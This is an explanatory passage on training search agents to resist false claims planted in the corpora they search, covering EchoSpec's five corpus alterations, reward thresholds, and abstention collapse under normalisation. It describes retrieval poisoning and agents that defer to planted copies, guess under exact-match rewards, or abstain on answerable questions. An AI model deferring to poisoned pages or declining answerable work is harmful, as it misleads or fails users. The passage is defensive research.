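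It is also unclear how to pair answers for an agent that searches several times. With a single passage, the software can place a remembered answer directly after it and calculate the answer's probability. In an agent's run, several queries and pages come between a passage and the final answer. A developer could insert the remembered answer after the last search, but a false first page may have shaped every later query. Changing only the final answer would leave those queries untrained.

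## Training in altered copies of the corpus

Knowledgeable-R1 can learn only from contradictions already in its training data. A developer can add more by altering the corpus that an agent searches. Yang and colleagues trained agents this way in the second half of *EchoSpec*. Their agents repeated planted claims much less often, but the training did not account for what the agents remembered.

### Five alterations

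Like the audit questions, the 3,968 training questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and each has a known source. The agent attempts each question in both the ordinary corpus and an altered one. The Flannery question from the audit can illustrate the five alterations. Its true answer is 1887, and the planted answer is 1890.

| Alteration | Share of altered attempts | Response that earns full reward |
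|---|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the source | 10% | 1887 |
| Add copies of a false claim | 40% | 1887 |
| Add copies of a true claim | 15% | 1887 |
| Rewrite the source to say 1890 | 10% | 1890 |
| Delete the source | 25% | Abstain |

As in the audit, the true and false copies differ only in the answer.

Deleting a source takes several steps, because other pages may repeat the fact. Yang and colleagues used the question, the article's title together with the answer, and the source passage as search queries. They hid any related passage in the top 30 results that gave the answer, and repeated the search up to four times. If the answer still turned up, they discarded the item.

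### Demonstrations of searching past the copies

Agents that encounter several false copies rarely keep searching beyond them, so reinforcement learning would have few good attempts to reward. Yang and colleagues therefore began with a warm-start, a short stage of supervised training on successful runs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model produced these runs using a note that listed the articles leading to the answer. The researchers removed the note from the runs before training the smaller agent on them.

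They kept a run only if it retrieved the source and gave the right answer, or abstained after at least three searches when the source was missing. The model also couldn't search for an article named only in the note until an earlier result had mentioned it. In the Flannery example, it would have to find a page connecting him to Hearst before searching for Hearst. Of the 3,582 runs that passed, 940 contained false copies, 246 had a deleted source, and none had a rewritten source.

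### When an answer is worth giving

The agent then trained by reinforcement learning for 200 steps, with six attempts per question in the ordinary corpus and six in an altered one. The reward depends on the answer, on whether the agent retrieved the source, and on whether the source was there to find:

| Response | Source available | Source deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer, source retrieved | 1 | Not possible |
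| Expected answer, source not retrieved | 0.25 | −λ |
| Abstention | 0 | 1 |
| Any other answer | −λ | −λ |

The penalty λ determines how confident an agent should be before it answers. Suppose the agent has retrieved the source and its answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. With λ = 1, it is 50%. If the agent hasn't retrieved the source, a right answer earns only 0.25, which raises the threshold at λ = 0.1 to 0.1/0.35, or 28.6%. The agent also earns a bonus for retrieving the source and the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it doesn't change the thresholds.

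Both thresholds apply only if the source exists, which an agent that has failed to find it can't know. Let *d* be the probability that the source has been deleted. Abstaining earns *d* on average. An agent that remembers the expected answer perfectly and gives it earns 0.25 if the source exists and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.25 − 0.35*d*, so abstaining is better once *d* exceeds about 18.5%.

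An agent could easily reach that point. One attempt in eight takes place in a corpus from which the source has been deleted. If the agent misses the source in 60% of the other attempts, about 19% of the attempts that end without the source will be ones where it was deleted. An agent that knows the answer but can't find the source then earns slightly more by abstaining.

### How exact match removes abstention

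Under exact match, λ and the threshold are both zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with the standard reward, and within 100 steps the rate at which it abstained when the source was missing fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) had already found that this kind of training makes models less likely to decline unanswerable maths problems, and *BAPO* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never admit that they don't know.

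In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same training method with different rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions from documents it was given. On the CRAG benchmark, the untrained model abstained on about 8% of questions. A reward that scored abstentions the same as errors reduced this to 0.2%, while a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer raised it to 24%. Compared with the untrained model, the second reward reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model trained with the first reward got more questions right, at 60.3%.

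### How normalisation cancels the penalty

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels λ when no attempt is right. Suppose two of six attempts abstain on an answerable question and four give wrong answers:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.067 | −0.67 |
| Standard deviation | 0.047 | 0.47 |
| Abstention, average subtracted | +0.067 | +0.67 |
| Wrong answer, average subtracted | −0.033 | −0.33 |
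| Abstention, also divided | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Wrong answer, also divided | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Multiplying λ by ten multiplies both the differences from the average and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. If *k* of *G* attempts abstain and the rest are wrong, an abstention gets +√((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and a wrong answer gets −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). Neither value depends on λ. When Yang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation, with λ at 0.1, within 50 steps the agent was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. They therefore subtract the average without dividing.

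*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division also changes the threshold once a model abstains most of the time. If one attempt in six answers and the others abstain, the answer gets an advantage of +2.24 if right and −2.24 if wrong, whatever λ is. Training then favors answering only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. With λ set to 0.1, the intended threshold is 9.1%, but the model would be trained to withhold even answers with a 40% chance of being right. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division can also have the opposite effect, making models overconfident when they are trained to predict uncertain outcomes.

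Leaving out the division doesn't always prevent a collapse into abstention. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without it, on a mixture of questions where answering everything would lose points on average. On questions the model knew, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps, although it still answered 94% to 97% of them correctly when forced to. They recommend training the model to always answer and report its confidence, then applying a confidence threshold after training. A penalty as low as 0.1 for wrong answers makes the collapse less likely, because answering everything then loses points only if fewer than 9.1% of the answers are right.

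### AWA-RL's attempt to restore abstention

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried to restore abstention in search agents without altering the corpus. Their method, AWA-RL, gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the agent is likely to get wrong. They first measure *p*, the share of attempts that an agent trained without abstention gets right on a question. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns

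1 − *p*^γ

where γ, which they call the courage factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.21 at 30% and 0.04 at 80%. Answering has the higher average reward once the success rate passes about 25%. During training, the software lowers the reward for abstaining if the agent does it more often than expected, and raises it if the agent does it less often.

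With this setting and a warm start, the agent abstained on 19.2% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy on all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

A fixed reward was much harder to control. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent without a warm-start and gave it a reward of only 0.05 for each abstention, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. Normalisation probably contributed, since they also divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. In a group with no right answers, a reward of 0.05 then has the same effect as one of 0.5. AWA-RL's adjustment can make the reward for abstaining negative, which discourages abstention even after this division.

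They also tried adding unanswerable questions to ordinary training, which is similar to deleting sources. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, an agent trained without a warm start abstained on 52.2% of test questions, while one trained with a warm start abstained on 1.8%. The best share of sources to delete therefore probably depends on the starting model.

In their own audit, Yang and colleagues found almost no abstention in the released AWA-RL agent. Even when they doubled its limit to eight searches, it abstained on only about 0.5% of questions with a deleted source. Zhang and colleagues had allowed it up to 20 turns, so it may still have been looking for evidence when it reached the eight-search limit. The audit may also have missed some refusals, because AWA-RL is instructed to write "not enough information", which isn't among the example phrases that Yang and colleagues list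 for their detection software.

### What the altered corpora changed

The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the audit's 1,114 test questions. As before, the switching columns cover only questions the agent answered correctly on the clean corpus.

| Training | Switched, 1 copy | Switched, 8 copies | Found the source, 8 copies | Correct, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
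| Exact match | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without the warm-start | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| Warm-start only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| Full EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |

With eight false copies, the full method cut the deference rate to 28.9%, less than half the rate after exact-match training. Yang and colleagues ran the full method three times, and the results varied by about 4.5 percentage points, far less than the difference between the two methods. Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained once, ended at 30.6%.

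Without the warm-start, the new reward did no better than exact match. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' earlier finding that behaviour a model rarely tries is hard to teach with reinforcement learning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, also trained without demonstrations, giving Qwen3.5-4B a fixed mixture of true and misleading text. The share of answers that were correct and free of the misleading material rose only from 22.5% to 26.5%, which wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

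The demonstrations need to be good. When the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own, deference to eight copies was 51.5%. A larger model wrote the better demonstrations, but without the note it is no more resistant to false copies than the smaller one, so its contribution was skill at following the note.

The penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on deference, which was 29.3% with λ at zero. But at that setting the agent abstained on only 20.6% of questions with a deleted source, compared with 37.6% under the full method.

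Training changed both how often the agent found the source and how often it switched after finding it. When forced to search at least three times, Search-R1 found the source slightly more often than the EchoSpec agent but switched about twice as often. When the EchoSpec agent had the source in view, it switched on only 5.6% of questions in one test set and 13.0% in the other.

Those two test sets show how far the resistance carries over to new text. Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the training claims, wrote the false pages in one set, and Phi-4 wrote those in the other. With eight copies, the agent switched on 19.0% of questions when the pages were by Qwen3-32B and 38.8% when they were by Phi-4. When it missed the source, the rates were 31.9% and 57.0%, and it abstained half as often with Phi-4's pages. Some of the resistance may therefore depend on recognising the style of the training claims.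 The resistance carried over better to different search engines, where the agent deferred 29.4% of the time with one and 25.1% with another.

### Low accuracy and unneeded abstention

An agent can avoid a false answer without giving the true one. With eight false copies, the EchoSpec agent answered 16.7% of all questions correctly, about three times the untrained model's rate. Even on the clean corpus, it answered only about 27% correctly. Part of the difficulty is finding the source, which the agent did on a quarter of the questions. Showing it five passages per search instead of three raised that share to 34.8% and accuracy to 20.2%.

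The Qwen agent also abstained on 27.8% of questions whose source was available, only about ten points less often than when the source was gone. Yang and colleagues found gaps of 5 to 10 points in agents without their training, so the training barely improved the Qwen agent's ability to tell the two situations apart. The Llama agent distinguished them much better, abstaining on 25.0% of questions with the source and 52.5% without it.

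Across seven ordinary question sets, the Qwen agent got 34.9% of questions right, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. Of the answers the Qwen agent gave, 47.1% were right. Search-R1 was wrong on 78% of the questions that the EchoSpec agent declined. Most of the abstentions therefore probably avoided an error, while roughly a fifth gave up an answer that a comparable agent could find.

The training mix also gives the agent a reason to distrust short, unsupported claims. False claims were added in 40% of altered attempts and true ones in 15%, so an added claim was false 73% of the time. This may be why the agent benefits less than Search-R1 from true claims. With eight true copies in the corpus, it answered 44.2% of the questions in the first test set correctly, compared with 62.5% for Search-R1. Unsupported claims on the live web are presumably right much more than 27% of the time, so an agent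 that kept this distrust there would wrongly reject many of them. Kim and colleagues saw a related problem in their small transformer, which read supplied text less well as contradictions became more common.

### The rewritten source

The reward favours over-deference when the source itself gives 1890, because an agent that retrieves it and answers 1890 earns 1, while one that answers 1887 from memory loses 0.1.

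Yang and colleagues intend this alteration to represent an update, where the agent should report what it reads in the current source instead of what it remembers. That is sensible if the fact has changed. But the agent would see the same text if someone had corrupted the article, so it can't learn from these examples when to trust the page.

An agent that remembers the truth also loses 0.1 if it gives that answer when the source has been deleted. When false copies surround an intact source, the agent earns 0.25 for a remembered answer and 1 if it also retrieves the source. Overall, the reward gives memory a small role as a fallback and otherwise favours the primary source's answer, which teaches the agent to rely on primary sources over copies. An agent could earn the full reward in every altered corpus without ever comparing its memory with a page.

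The more the agent knows, the more often this conflicts with a correct memory. Judging by what it can answer on HotpotQA and MuSiQue without documents, Qwen2.5-7B might know the answers to about 13% of the training questions. False copies would then contradict a correct memory in about 5% of altered attempts, and a rewritten source in a little over 1%.

With rewritten sources, the trained agent gave the new answer to 13.5% and 16.9% of questions in the two test sets, up from 7.9% and 10.2% before training. Those rates are only 52% and 59% of its accuracy with the original sources, while Search-R1 kept 62% and 68% of its accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall to the agent abstaining when an edited page conflicts with its memory. If they are right, the trained agent may still weigh pages against its memory to a small extent. But they didn't record what the agent remembered,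 so it could also have abstained because it failed to find the page.

Trusting primary sources protects an agent against copied rumours, but not against errors in the primary sources or pages that an attacker has written to look like them.

### What a training set covering all four cases would need

To teach a model to weigh its memory against retrieved pages, a training set would have to combine right and wrong memories with right and wrong pages. The developer would first need to know what the model remembers. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question without documents and classed the question as unknown if none was right. To create conflicts, the developer would also need to know whether the wrong answers agree, because a model that gives 256 different answers has no belief for a page to contradict. For questions with several steps, the developer would need to check each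 fact separately.

The developer could then give each remembered answer both a true page and a false one:

| Memory | Page | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The shared answer |
| Wrong | Right | The page's answer |
| Right | Wrong | The remembered answer, or a further search that confirms it |
| Wrong | Wrong | A further search, or abstention if nothing better exists |

The reward would have to depend on the facts rather than the altered corpus. The pages would also need accurate clues to their reliability, such as a date, a publisher with a record of errors, or a second source. *MetaResearcher* (2026) describes a training environment with more varied material, including fabricated articles in the style of respected journals, experts who contradict each other, and accurate articles with one false paragraph. The falsehoods must be distinguishable from the truth through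 careful analysis. Using several models to write the false pages would make it harder for an agent to learn one writer's style.

The agent would also have to use its memory during the search. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent answer each of its own search queries from memory, with the rest of the run hidden, then shows it that answer beside the retrieved passages. The agent must declare which of the two it relied on, and it earns extra reward if its final answer matches the declared source. Both the agent and the developer can therefore see when the two disagree. However, the training corpus was the ordinary 2018 Wikipedia, so the agent would rarely have seen a case where its memory was right and a page was wrong.

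A single check before training of what a model can answer from memory would soon go out of date. An agent can learn to answer questions from memory that it once had to look up, so *SAAS* (2026) repeatedly compares the current model's attempts with and without search. Cheng and colleagues tried a check that needs less computation, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether it could answer without searching. Classifiers fitted before training had fallen to about 0.5 by step 150, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Refitting them every 25 steps kept them near 0.8. The decline may reflect a change in what the models knew or only in how they represented it, but either change would make the old labels unreliable.

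Finally, the demonstrations would have to cover all four cases. Yang and colleagues' warm-start includes only runs that end with the source in view or with an abstention, so none shows the agent keeping a well-founded memory when the best available page is wrong.
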